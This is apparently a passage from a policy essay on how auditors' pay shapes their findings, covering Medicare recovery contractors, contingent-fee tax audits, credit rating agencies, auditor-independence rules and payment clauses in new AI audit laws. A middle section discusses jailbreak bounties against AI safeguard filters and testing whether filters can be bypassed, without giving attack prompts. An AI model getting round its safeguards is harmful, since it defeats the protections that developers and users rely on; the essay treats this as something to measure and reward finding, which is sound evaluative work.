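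Other terms limit the harm a firm can do instead of changing what it earns. CMS must approve every topic a firm reviews. It also caps the number of records the firm can demand from each provider, with a lower cap for providers with few denied claims. The firm can't target a claim just because it is large, and can't reopen one that Medicare paid more than three years ago. Without such limits, every request for records would take up the provider's time while giving the firm a chance of a fee. In 2022, the firms found an improper payment in only about a third of the records they obtained.

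In 2026, Medicare began a model that applies a related incentive before treatment. Companies use AI and data analysis to review requests for selected services, and Medicare will reward them for reducing unnecessary spending, as MedPAC describes. When a reviewer wrongly flags a treatment that has already happened, the hospital loses money that it may recover on appeal. A mistake before treatment could also delay the patient's care.

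### What the fee leaves out

Because Medicare pays its contractors a share of the money involved in each error, they have less reason to collect large numbers of trivial errors than reviewers who earn a flat sum per fault. But the fee covers only errors that have a dollar amount. MedPAC describes the contractors' current review topics as well defined, and its examples include claims for replacement hip braces that patients didn't yet need. Other contractors investigate suspected fraud.

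The 2025 terms also require a contractor to report possible problems with the quality of care immediately. Such a problem could well be the most important thing it finds in a patient's records. But by law, contractors are paid only out of recovered money, so a contractor that reports dangerous care earns nothing unless the bill was also wrong.

Contractors are also paid a fee for finding underpayments, but they still find far more overpayments. In 2022, the contractor for medical equipment and home health care collected overpayments on 84,384 claims and restored underpayments on seven. Providers may seldom bill too little, and when a provider forgets to bill for a service, CMS doesn't count that as an underpayment. But contractors also choose which claims to examine, and a provider that has been overpaid is unlikely to ask for a review.

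### Tax auditors on commission

State and local governments in the US have used similar contracts to check tax returns and unclaimed property, such as old deposits and uncashed cheques that companies must eventually hand over to the state. About 27 counties in North Carolina used outside firms for property tax audits and paid them as much as 35% of the additional tax assessed, according to NCCBI's *Contingent Fee Audits*, a position paper from the state's largest business group. If the fee depends on the assessment, as that description suggests, then unlike Medicare's contractors, these firms can earn more by making a high estimate, even before anyone has collected the money.

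Tax Executives Institute's *State and Local Tax Policy Statement Regarding Contingency Fee Audit Arrangements* argues that a government must determine the correct amount of tax, and that an auditor with a stake in the outcome makes the system less fair and impartial. The institute wants states to stop using contingent-fee audit contracts for all taxes, fees and unclaimed property. According to the AICPA, the Council on State Taxation, a business group, told North Carolina's legislators that such contracts create incentives to distort the tax system for private gain. Both groups speak for companies that would rather face fewer audits, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Taxpayers have to answer the auditor's questions and can't choose an auditor with less of a stake in the result.

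A government could reply that it can't afford enough specialist staff, and that without outside firms some companies would underpay at everyone else's expense. It could also say that the auditor only proposes a figure, which an official must approve and the taxpayer can challenge. The strength of this reply depends on whether the official actually re-examines the figure. The government also gains from a high assessment, so its approval isn't a neutral check. If it pays the auditor 35% of the extra tax, it keeps the other 65%.

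Some courts have struck down these contracts as contrary to public policy, while others have upheld them where no statute forbade them, according to Mondaq's *A Dangerous Game*. North Carolina's Supreme Court allowed contingent-fee property tax audits in 1993. The legislature later restricted contingent-fee audits, starting in October 2012 for the state's revenue department and treasurer and in July 2013 for local governments. The local restrictions were due to expire in July 2015.

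Alabama bans contingent fees for auditors and hearing officers in tax cases, but the tax lawyer Weintraub notes that the ban doesn't cover unclaimed property. Including hearing officers is sensible, because an appeal offers little protection if the person deciding it earns more when the taxpayer loses. The exemption for unclaimed property is harder to defend, because an auditor may have to estimate what a company owes when it no longer has its old records, and an estimate leaves more room for bias than a missing payment does. Weintraub also describes a National Conference of State Legislatures resolution that opposed outside auditors who don't use the taxpayer's books and records.

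### Bounties for software flaws and jailbreaks

Software companies accept bounties more willingly than taxpayers do, partly because they choose to offer them. In a typical bug bounty, a company promises to pay outsiders who report security flaws in its products. To be paid, they usually have to be the first to report the flaw, stay within the systems the company has listed, and explain the flaw well enough for the company to reproduce it. The company decides whether the report is valid and bases the reward on how serious it judges the flaw to be.

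AI developers have extended these bounties to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give answers that its safeguards should block. In May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many dangerous questions, that could get past filters it had not yet released. Later that year, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of its test questions about biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers using several prompts.

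False alarms are less of a problem here than in a tax audit, because the developer can test a hunter's claim that a prompt defeats a filter by entering the prompt. Hunters aren't paid for a confident claim alone, but the developer still has to spend time on bad reports, and experts may have to judge whether an answer is dangerous or only sounds dangerous.

The developer has the more serious conflict of interest, because it saves money by rejecting a valid report or calling the flaw minor. A bounty hunter may have nobody independent to appeal to, whereas a provider that disputes a Medicare denial can eventually reach a judge. A bounty program could offer something similar if the developer gave the prize money to an outside body and let it decide who had earned it.

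An unclaimed prize is also hard to interpret. If ten equally skilled teams compete for $25,000 and one of them is certain to win, each wins $2,500 on average, which might not cover a day of a specialist team's time. So the prize may go unclaimed because the filter is strong, or because the people most able to defeat it had better-paid work.

### Why finding a fault is easier to check than finding none

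A payer can check an auditor's claim to have found a fault by looking at the fault. A working jailbreak, for example, proves that a filter can be bypassed. But the payer can check a claim that there are no faults only by judging how thorough the search was, because even after a thousand failed jailbreaks the next one might succeed.

Suppose a flaw exists and each serious attempt has an independent 5% chance of finding it. Ten attempts would still have a 60% chance of missing it, and it would take about 60 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. These figures depend on the 5% rate, and nobody knows in advance how hard an undiscovered flaw is to find.

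Random testing can give more limited assurance. If a tester tries 1,000 inputs chosen at random from normal use and none causes a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. That would be reassuring for a system used 100 times, but a system used a million times a day could still fail up to about 3,000 times a day. The result is also of little use for predicting failures under attack, because attackers don't choose inputs at random.

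Medicare separates the two tasks. Its recovery auditors look for claims that are likely to be wrong, and the law bars them from selecting claims at random except to establish an error rate. CMS uses a different programme to estimate how much of its spending is improper. In 2025 that programme checked a random sample of about 37,500 claims and found an error rate of 6.6%. The recovery auditors found errors in about a third of the records they examined in 2022 because they had chosen suspicious ones, so their results could not have provided that estimate.

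If a bounty hunter finds no faults, that may be useful evidence for an auditor, who can ask how many people tried, for how long and with what access. It isn't an audit opinion, because the auditor still has to judge whether the whole search was good enough. Paying the auditor for each fault would reward an adverse opinion, just as a success fee rewards a favourable one.

### Paying for being right

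An auditor's pay can instead depend on whether a later check confirms the report, whether or not the report found faults. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors earned more when their readings matched re-checks. Medicare's 2025 terms add a small bonus for accuracy to a fee that otherwise rewards finding errors.

A fee can reward honest reporting even when the auditor reports a probability instead of a pass or fail. Suppose an auditor reports a chance r that a system will fail a later test. The auditor receives $100,000 × (1 − (r − x)²), where x is 1 if the system fails the test and 0 if it passes. An auditor who believes the chance is 30% and says so expects $79,000. Reporting 10% to please the client would reduce the expected fee to $75,000, and so would reporting 50% to look tough. Under this formula, the auditor always expects the most money from reporting an honest estimate.

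This works only if someone can later check whether the auditor was right. An inspector can measure smoke from the same chimney again, but if an adverse report stops a product from being released, nobody will find out whether it would have caused harm. If the developer instead fixes the fault, a correct warning will look mistaken because the harm never occurs.

Whoever judges the auditor's findings also has to be neutral. If the auditee decides whether the report was accurate, the payment rewards the auditor for pleasing the auditee. A government that collects the extra tax has the opposite bias, toward accepting the findings. CMS uses a separate firm to validate findings, although CMS also benefits when contractors recover money.

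The check also has to come soon. An auditor who must wait ten years for part of the fee will value that part less. By then the auditor may have retired or closed the firm, and the payer may no longer exist. Even a delay of a few months can make the result ambiguous if the system has changed since the audit.

The claim "this filter can be bypassed" meets these conditions fairly well. An independent tester can run the prompt within minutes on a saved copy of the same model and filter. Either a bounty or a payment for accuracy could work if the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a bypass, though an expert may have to judge the answers without knowing who submitted them. Nothing that happens by the payment date could prove the opposite claim, that nobody can bypass the filter, although a later bypass would disprove it.

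The claim "this model poses low catastrophic risk" meets none of the conditions well. A catastrophe might take years to happen, and a year without one would be likely whether the annual risk was 0.1% or 1%. Under the formula above, an auditor who believed the risk was 1% but reported 0.1% would lose only $8.10 on average, because the formula barely distinguishes two small probabilities. Even a slight hope of further work from the developer could outweigh that loss. Cutting the auditor's fee would also be a trivial response if the catastrophe did happen.

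Parts of the claim may still be testable. An auditor might predict that a team of specialists will fail to bypass the filter in 40 hours, or that the developer's monitoring will catch at least 95% of planted attacks. An independent team could check both predictions within weeks, and the auditor's pay could depend on their accuracy. But the auditor must also judge whether good results on those tests mean that the model is safe enough to release, and no quick re-check can show whether that judgment is correct.

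## Does a fixed fee make an auditor independent?

Under a fixed fee, an auditor earns as much for an adverse report as for a favourable one, but only on the current job. An auditee that dislikes the report can hire somebody else next year, and the auditor loses the future work it expected from that client. An outside evaluator of AI models may likewise hope for access to a developer's next model. Bans on contingent fees don't cover these incentives, because the contract needn't mention them.

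### What an auditor stands to lose

Suppose an auditor on a fixed fee expects to make a profit of $200,000 from the same client at the end of each of the next five years. At a discount rate of 10%, those profits are worth about $758,000 today. If the client has a 10% chance of dismissing the auditor after a clean opinion and a 50% chance after an adverse one, an adverse opinion costs the auditor 40% of that amount on average, or about $303,000.

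That is almost the same as the explicit $300,000 bonus in the threshold model, and has almost the same effect. The auditor would now pass anything with less than an 81% chance of being deficient, up from 20%. The $30,000 search for a hidden fault also stops being worthwhile, because it now gains the auditor less than $15,000 on average.

"Profit" here has to mean money that the auditor couldn't make elsewhere, because a firm with a queue of equally profitable clients can replace one it loses. The best-known explanation of why an existing client is worth more than a new one is in DeAngelo's *Auditor independence, ‘low balling,’ and disclosure regulation* (1981). Simunic and Stein's *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (1986) sets out the argument step by step. An auditor learns how a client's business and records work, so later audits cost less than the first. A rival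 would have to pay for that learning again, so the current auditor can charge more than its own costs without losing the client.

Rival firms expect these later profits, so they compete for them by offering a low fee in the first year, a practice called low balling. In the example, a bidder would accept a first-year loss of up to $758,000 to win the client. If the first audit costs $2 million, competition could push the fee down to about $1.24 million. The auditor then makes no more than a normal return over the whole relationship. But after the first year it has already spent the $758,000, and can recover it only if the client stays. So strong competition for new clients doesn't make auditors indifferent to losing existing ones. Banning low first-year fees wouldn't either, because an auditor would still lose the later profits if the client left.

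DeAngelo also argued that an auditor's other clients give it a reason to stay independent, because it risks losing them if somebody finds out that it bent the rules for one client. The profits from those other clients act as a "collateral bond". Suppose the chance of discovery is 10%, and discovery would cost a firm a fifth of its other clients, each worth $758,000. For a firm with 50 other clients, a false pass has an expected cost of $758,000, well above the $303,000 at stake with the client it wants to please. For a firm with five other clients, the expected cost is only $76,000. DeAngelo concluded that larger firms would be more independent. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, also treats future profits as a way to enforce good work, and considers a diversified client base the most important private safeguard.

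Simunic and Stein called DeAngelo's argument mechanistic and pointed out that nobody had yet shown a significant learning curve in auditing. The collateral bond also depends on what the other clients want. Clients that need a credible audit may leave a firm whose reputation is damaged, but those that want leniency don't have that reason to leave.

### Shopping for an opinion

The threat of dismissal is stronger if the client can find a more accommodating auditor. Searching for one is called opinion shopping. Early American studies concluded that it didn't work, because a new auditor's first opinion was generally no more favourable than the old auditor's last.

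*Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) instead compares the new auditor's opinion with the one the old auditor would have given this year if the company had kept it. Suppose 100 struggling companies change auditors. Their old auditors gave 40 of them unfavourable opinions last year and would have given 70 this year, while the new auditors give 40. The number of unfavourable opinions is the same as last year, but switching has spared 30 companies an unfavourable opinion.

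Nobody can observe the opinion that a dismissed auditor would have given, so Lennox estimated it with a statistical model, using data on companies that changed auditors and companies that didn't. The model predicted each company's chance of an unfavourable opinion under its old auditor and under a new one, based on facts such as its debts, profits and previous opinion. Lennox found that British companies were more likely to dismiss their auditor when the model predicted that a change would lower that chance.

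American companies could hide less about a change of auditor, because they had to report it promptly and disclose any disagreement with the old auditor. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) applied the same method to 18,445 cases from 1996 to 1998 in which a US company kept its auditor and 828 in which it dismissed one. About 7% of the opinions were unfavourable, and most of those warned that the company might not survive. Lennox again found opinion shopping, and estimated that it motivated 17% of the dismissals, or about 140. These came later in the reporting period than other dismissals. The companies may have been waiting to see the old auditor's opinion, leaving the new auditor less time to find problems, or taking longer to find a compliant firm.

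The model uses a company's odds as evidence of its motive, so it can't separate companies that want a false pass from those escaping an auditor who really is too cautious. The 140 dismissals make up less than 1% of the sample, but that figure is a poor guide to how much pressure auditors feel, because a client has no need to dismiss an auditor who gives in.

A client may be able to shop for a favorable opinion without changing audit firms. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, found that Chinese companies successfully influenced which partner within the firm led their audit, and were more likely to succeed if they were economically important to the firm. In Spain, Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, found successful shopping between firms but none between partners. The local audit market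 therefore seems to affect how companies shop.

### When bond issuers began to pay for ratings

Credit rating agencies show what can happen when the payer changes. An agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, a loan that investors can trade. Moody's began publishing ratings in 1909 and sold them to investors in manuals. In the early 1970s the major agencies began charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell bonds.

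Nobody has established why rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers. White's *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis* lists several possible reasons. Photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share a rating manual without paying. The bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 may have made issuers willing to pay to reassure investors. The agencies may also have realised belatedly how much issuers needed them, because regulators had barred banks from holding low-rated bonds since 1936. The switch may also have been partly chance, because an information business can charge either side of its market, as newspapers charge both readers and advertisers.

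Moody's began charging issuers four years before Standard & Poor's (S&P) did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them in July 1974, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. This reduced the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer $51,000 a year, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

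Because Moody's is the benchmark, the rise cannot be explained by bonds in general becoming safer. Jiang and colleagues also report that the rise was confined to bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, the bonds on which an agency or an issuer has the most to gain from a generous rating.

However, higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after the switch, agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default than those paid by investors. S&P's earlier ratings may have been too harsh, and the new fees may have paid for better research. The increase was concentrated in high-fee bonds, which is consistent with either bias or better research. The 1974 evidence is convincing that the source of payment changed the ratings, but less convincing that it made them misleading.

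### Paid only if chosen

White argues that the agencies' concern for their reputations kept their conflict of interest under control for about 30 years. They rated thousands of issuers, so no single one had much power over them, and outside analysts could easily spot a bad rating of an ordinary company. But a few investment banks put together most mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds that pay investors from a pool of home loans. Those banks could threaten to take all their business to another agency. The securities were also harder for outsiders to check and more profitable to rate.

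The way the agencies charged made this worse. According to a 2008 announcement by New York's attorney general (Mondo Visione, *Attorney General Cuomo Announces Landmark Reform Agreements With The Nation’s Three Principal*), an agency typically earned a fee only if the bank chose it to give the final rating. Banks could show a pool of loans to several agencies, get free previews of their assessments, and hire the one with the best rating. Even if the contract stated a fixed fee, the agency's chance of earning it depended on its rating.

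Previews can inflate published ratings even if every agency is honest, because the bank chooses which rating investors see. Suppose three agencies assess a security independently, each with a 50% chance of rating it correctly, a 25% chance of rating it too high and a 25% chance of rating it too low. If the bank always hires the agency with the highest rating, the published rating is too high 58% of the time and too low less than 2% of the time.

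Some rating agencies did lower their standards. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Partners Secure Nearly $864 Million Settlement With Moody's* lists what Moody's acknowledged when it settled with the federal government, 21 states and the District of Columbia. Moody's had left its business unit managers to resolve the "dilemma" between maintaining the quality of ratings and winning business. From 2004 it gave some complex securities its top rating, Aaa, under a more lenient standard than the one it had published. Many issuers knew this, but Moody's didn't tell the market. In October 2007 a senior manager wrote that a colleague's first check had found ratings of mortgage securities "4 notches off" (a notch is one step on the rating scale).

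Investors lost a lot of money because of these mistakes. A US Senate investigation found that the agencies kept giving mortgage securities top ratings for months after the housing market began to collapse. The investigators said the mass downgrades of July 2007 were perhaps "the immediate trigger for the financial crisis" (Insurance Journal, 2011). They also concluded that the agencies had depended on Wall Street firms for new business (Panchuk, 2011, *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*).

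The fee wasn't the only cause. White blames it less than the regulations that made banks, insurers and pension funds follow the ratings of a few approved agencies, so any mistake spread through the whole system. The agencies also made overly optimistic assumptions about mortgage borrowers, and an agency with no conflict of interest could have done the same.

In the 2008 agreements with New York, the three largest rating agencies promised to charge for their work whether or not the bank chose them, and to disclose every mortgage pool they had reviewed, which would let investors see when an issuer had consulted an agency and then not used its rating. The agreements ran for 42 months and changed fees only for riskier, "non-prime" mortgage securities, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Rating Agencies Enter Into Cooperation Agreement*. CBS News' *N.Y. attorney general eyes credit ratings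 agencies* describes the new charge as a partial upfront payment, which suggests that the rest could still depend on being chosen. Even an agency paid in full for a rejected rating would know that the bank could leave it out of the next deal.

Charging investors instead wouldn't guarantee neutral ratings. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises an experiment in which participants acting as raters gave a company higher ratings if an important client would profit from a rise in the value of its securities, and lower ratings if the client would profit from a fall. The bias was smaller when the company had more sophisticated investors, who might notice it. People could also still copy ratings without paying for them. In the theoretical model in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023), payment by investors is efficient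 if the agency can prevent this. If it can't, investors get too little information.

### What the safeguards do

Under the IESBA's code, any fee that a client negotiates and pays creates a self-interest threat, even if the fee is fixed. But according to the IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021), users of accounts generally recognise and accept that clients negotiate and pay the fee. The IESBA therefore tries to limit the threat without changing who pays.

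The code's firmest limit is on a firm's financial dependence on one client. If a listed company or other public-interest client provides more than 15% of a firm's total fees for two years running, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the second year's audit before it issues its opinion. It must arrange that review if doing so could reduce the threat to its independence to an acceptable level. After five consecutive years above 15%, the firm must resign once it has issued the fifth opinion, unless there is a compelling public-interest reason to stay, such as a lack of other firms able to do the work. A regulator or professional body must agree to the exception, and an outside accountant must review each later audit before the firm issues its opinion. For other clients, the threshold is 30% over five years, and the firm must consider a review but doesn't have to resign.

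The 15% rule matters mostly to small firms. A firm with $10 million in revenue reaches the threshold with a client that pays $1.5 million, but a firm with $2 billion would need one that pays $300 million. At the larger firm, a $3 million client could still provide most of one partner's income. To address this threat, the code suggests keeping the partner's pay from depending significantly on that client's fees, but it sets no percentage. The outside reviewer may come from another firm in the same network, according to staff guidance in IESBA's *Revised Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2022). Such a reviewer may share some of the firm's interest in keeping a large client.

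Rotation limits how long an auditor can stay. In the earlier example, an auditor that can serve only one more year after the current one has about $182,000 of future profit at stake, so an adverse opinion costs it $73,000 on average instead of $303,000. In its final year it has no renewal to lose. Rotating only the partner has less effect, because the firm still wants to keep the client. Rotation also gives the client more chances to shop for a lenient auditor. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent widespread false reporting while each plant still chose its next auditor.

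Audit committees, the groups of company directors who oversee the audit, can take that choice away from the managers whose accounts are audited. IESBA's staff describe the committees' role in hiring auditors and agreeing fees as a check on the client-pays model. Lennox's American study found that committees were more likely to disapprove of a dismissal when opinion shopping seemed to be the motive. Independent members were also more likely to leave committees that disapproved. Some may have resigned in protest, and managers may have pushed others out. This part of the study covered only companies that dismissed their auditors, so it can't show how often committees prevented a dismissal. Lennox also had to infer disapproval statistically, because companies disclosed only whether the committee had approved.

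Public inspection instead increases the chance that somebody discovers a false pass. In the threshold model, raising that chance from 10% to 20% would lower the threshold from 81% to 45%. Bringing the threshold back to 20% would require a 48% chance of discovery, which inspectors are unlikely to achieve if they examine only a small sample of audits.

Limits on other services reduce the amount the auditor can lose. Suppose the client also buys advice that earns the firm another $400,000 a year in profit, and would move all its business at once. The expected cost of an adverse opinion then triples to about $910,000, more than enough to make it profitable to pass accounts the auditor knows are wrong. The IESBA's code forbids a firm to let other services influence the audit fee, so a firm can't sell a cheap audit to win consultancy work, though it may pass on savings from what it learned while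 doing other work for the client. The code sets no limit on the ratio of other fees to audit fees, because the IESBA thought a single cap wouldn't suit every country.

### Is the ban on contingent fees arbitrary?

If every fee from a client gives the auditor a reason to please it, a critic could fairly ask why the rules forbid the $300,000 bonus in the example but allow a hope of renewal worth $303,000. When a client buys several services, the hope of renewal may well be worth more than the bonus. The ban therefore can't be justified by claiming that an explicitly contingent fee is always the larger incentive.

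| | Bonus for a clean opinion | Hope of future work |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The contract sets it | It depends on future profits and on how likely the client is to leave |
| Certainty | The auditor collects it after a clean opinion | The client may leave anyway, or may stay after an adverse opinion |
| Visibility | The parties must agree on it, usually in writing | Neither side has to mention it |
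| Ease of enforcement | One document can prove a breach | A regulator can limit dependence, but can rarely prove why a client changed auditors |

The difference in certainty matters because the hope of future work can sometimes encourage an auditor to be strict. A company whose lenders want a demanding auditor may keep one that gave it an adverse opinion, and an audit firm with many such clients would lose business by becoming lenient, but a bonus for a clean opinion never rewards strictness. IESBA's staff similarly explain the ban by saying that such a fee might motivate an auditor to give a clean report "regardless of the engagement circumstances".

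The ban on success fees is also easy to obey, because an auditee can pay a fixed, hourly or staged fee instead and still get its audit. A ban on all payment by auditees would require somebody else to choose the auditor and fund the audit. That may be worth doing, but regulators can ban success fees without waiting for it.

Permitting the bonus would also add to the pressure that the hope of renewal already puts on the auditor. In the threshold model, a false pass has an expected cost of $400,000 to the auditor. The bonus is worth $300,000 and the hope of renewal $303,000, so an auditor with only one of these incentives would still refuse to pass a system it knew to be deficient. Together they are worth $603,000, so an auditor with both would profit from passing it.

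## Which rules for AI audits forbid payment tied to results?

Three recent laws expressly forbid tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result: the European Union's Digital Services Act, an Illinois law on frontier AI, and California's SB 813, which covers independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that would assess the risks of AI systems. Another California law, AB 1405, bars AI auditors from having interests that would impair their independence, but it exempts reasonable pay for the audit and doesn't mention results. As of early October 2026, only the European ban applied to audits already taking place.

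The rules differ on whether a company can make part of an auditor's fee depend on the result. For example, a contract might set a fee of $1 million, with half due only if the auditor certifies compliance. An auditor who found a serious breach would then lose $500,000.

### The European rule for online platforms

The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines, not AI models as such. The largest platforms and search engines must have an independent audit at least once a year, and the audit report should give a clear opinion on whether the service complies, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*.

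Article 37, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, rules out auditors who work for "fees which are contingent on the result of the audit". The test clause breaches this condition even though half the fee is fixed. A bonus for each breach found would also be forbidden, as it would be under the accounting bans.

Article 37 also limits the future work an auditor can expect from a platform. An auditor can't have audited the same platform for more than 10 consecutive years, and must promise not to sell it certain other services for 12 months after the audit. The 10-year limit is loose. In the earlier example, the auditor expected five more years of profit from a client, and an adverse opinion cost about $303,000 on average. An auditor in the first of ten years can expect nine more, which raises that cost to about $461,000.

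The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which supplements the act, sets out steps that platforms must follow to verify that their auditor is capable and independent, according to EU Reporter. So the company that negotiates the fee also has to check that the fee is proper. This is an odd arrangement, but it does prevent the platform from claiming that it didn't know the terms.

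### Illinois: the developer may pay, but not for the answer

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first US state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't start until 1 January 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of "large frontier developers". These are companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire a third party every year to check whether it has met the act's requirements for the plan and related disclosures.

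The act bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but "shall not condition any payment or the amount of any payment" on the results. The test clause breaches this rule, as would a contract under which the developer paid the auditor $1 million for a finding of compliance and $900,000 for anything else.

An Illinois contract that makes payment due on "certification" is ambiguous. Every audit report must carry the lead auditor's signature "certifying the results of the audit", whatever they are. A payment due when the lead auditor certifies the results is therefore an ordinary payment on delivery, while one due when the auditor certifies compliance is a success fee.

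The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and list any "material deviations", and two competent auditors could disagree about what is substantial or material. A $500,000 stake could easily sway these judgements.

However, the fee rule covers only the annual compliance audit. Developers may also hire outsiders to test a model for catastrophic risks before release. The act requires large developers to disclose how far these evaluators were involved, but it doesn't regulate how they are paid. A developer could offer a testing firm a bonus for finding that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon without breaking the fee rule. The annual auditor might later use that firm's report as evidence that the developer had followed its plan.

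### California's two laws

California enacted AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Both require the state's Government Operations Agency to oversee AI auditors, but they treat fees differently.

SB 813 gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but not on terms that make any payment, or its amount, depend on the results of the assessment. The Illinois act has similar wording, but it forbids the developer to impose such terms, while California forbids the IVO to accept them.

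The test clause would therefore disqualify an IVO, but designation is voluntary. SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an IVO or have an audit, and the bill's fee rule doesn't cover evaluators that never apply for designation.

An earlier version of the bill defined an IVO as an organisation with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assesses. The final law dropped the word "financial" and added the rule on fees. Dropping the word makes the law easier to apply, because an IVO whose income comes from developers' fees clearly depends on them financially. But it also allows one developer to provide most of an IVO's income, unless the agency decides that this would affect the IVO's judgement.

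The legislature also made a favourable report less valuable to developers. One early draft made certification a defence to liability when someone sued a developer over harm caused by its AI, and a later draft created a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant in such a case but doesn't settle it, so a developer has less reason to pay extra for a pass.

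AB 1405 covers more auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the agency. A covered AI audit is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor can't take on an audit if it has a financial, business or other interest that is likely to compromise its independence. "Reasonable compensation" for the audit doesn't count as such an interest "by itself".

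### Does a ban on financial interests cover the fee?

An auditor could plausibly argue that AB 1405 allows the test clause, because the $1 million is compensation for an audit and is reasonable if it is a normal price for the work. The legislature banned payment by result in SB 813 on the same day, so a court might infer that it left the ban out of AB 1405 on purpose.

The argument against the clause is stronger. A flat $1 million fee gives the auditor no stake in either answer, and the exemption exists because nobody could sell an audit without it. The test clause adds a $500,000 stake in one answer, which is more than compensation "by itself". AB 1405 also requires auditors to exercise objective and impartial judgement. The comparison with SB 813 proves little, since AB 1405's general ban on harmful interests may already cover what SB 813 spells out.

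AB 1405 probably bars the test clause, but this won't be certain until the agency or a court decides. The law lets the agency adopt regulations and further standards on independence, so it can settle the question before 2029 by copying the sentence about payment from SB 813.

The Illinois act avoids this uncertainty by putting the permission and the ban in the same sentence. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written while the act was still a bill, describes payment for the audit as an exception to the ban on financial interests, with a further rule that the payment can't depend on the results. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes the payment rule the same way. Without that rule, Illinois would have had the same problem as AB 1405, because a court would have had to let developers pay their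 auditors somehow and then decide which kinds of payment were acceptable.

### Changing the clause

A company that can't use the test clause might try a similar contract term. In the table below, "general rule" means that the law doesn't expressly ban the term, so a regulator would have to rely on a broader requirement, such as to be independent or to avoid conflicts of interest.

| Contract term | Digital Services Act | Illinois | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
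|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the fee is due only if the auditor certifies compliance | Express ban | Express ban | Express ban | General rule |
| The auditor earns $10,000 for each breach found | Express ban | Express ban | Express ban | General rule |
| Half the fee is due when the company releases its next product | General rule | General rule | General rule | General rule |
| The company sends a bonus after a favourable report, without having promised one | General rule | General rule | General rule and market-rate limit | General rule |
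| An investor promises the auditor a bonus for a favourable report | Express ban | General rule | Express ban, probably | General rule |

The express bans mention only payment tied to the result of the audit or assessment, not payment tied to later events. The most tempting payment of that second kind is a bonus if the product is released. Lawmakers could have copied the international accounting code, which also covers fees that relate to the outcome of a transaction.

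General rules on auditors' interests may work better than specific bans on fees tied to results. AB 1405 never mentions such fees, but it would probably bar a bonus paid when the product is released, because a stake in the release is an interest that could well impair an auditor's judgement. The general rule in Illinois is narrower because it bars only a financial interest "in the other party". An auditor could argue that a release bonus is part of its pay, which the act allows, and not an interest in the developer.

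Unpromised bonuses are difficult to ban because no stated condition ties them to a result. SB 813's limit of "reasonable market rates" may help. If comparable audits cost $1 million and an IVO receives $2 million, the agency can object without proving that anyone agreed on a bonus. An extra $100,000 would be much harder to challenge, since audit prices will vary by more than that.

If an investor offers the auditor a bonus tied to results, whether the bonus is forbidden depends on whom the law binds. The Digital Services Act rules out an auditor that works for a contingent fee, whoever pays it. SB 813 bars the independent verification organization from accepting terms that condition "any payment" on results, which probably includes payments from outsiders. The Illinois ban applies to conditions that the developer imposes, so it doesn't clearly cover a promise from one of the developer's shareholders.

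Payment for accuracy, like the bonus in the Gujarat experiment, is a harder case than any in the table. Suppose an auditor earns an extra $100,000 if an independent team later confirms its conclusion. The payment depends partly on the audit's result, because the team compares that result with its own, but it doesn't favour either answer. A court might allow it for that reason, but a cautious lawyer would still advise an Illinois developer against it because the act has no exception for neutral incentives.

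### Rules that leave the fee open

California and New York had laws on frontier AI before Illinois acted. California's has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but Latham & Watkins notes that each developer describes its own commitment and has no duty to have an audit. A developer could describe its use of an outside evaluator without revealing that the evaluator's bonus depended on the results.

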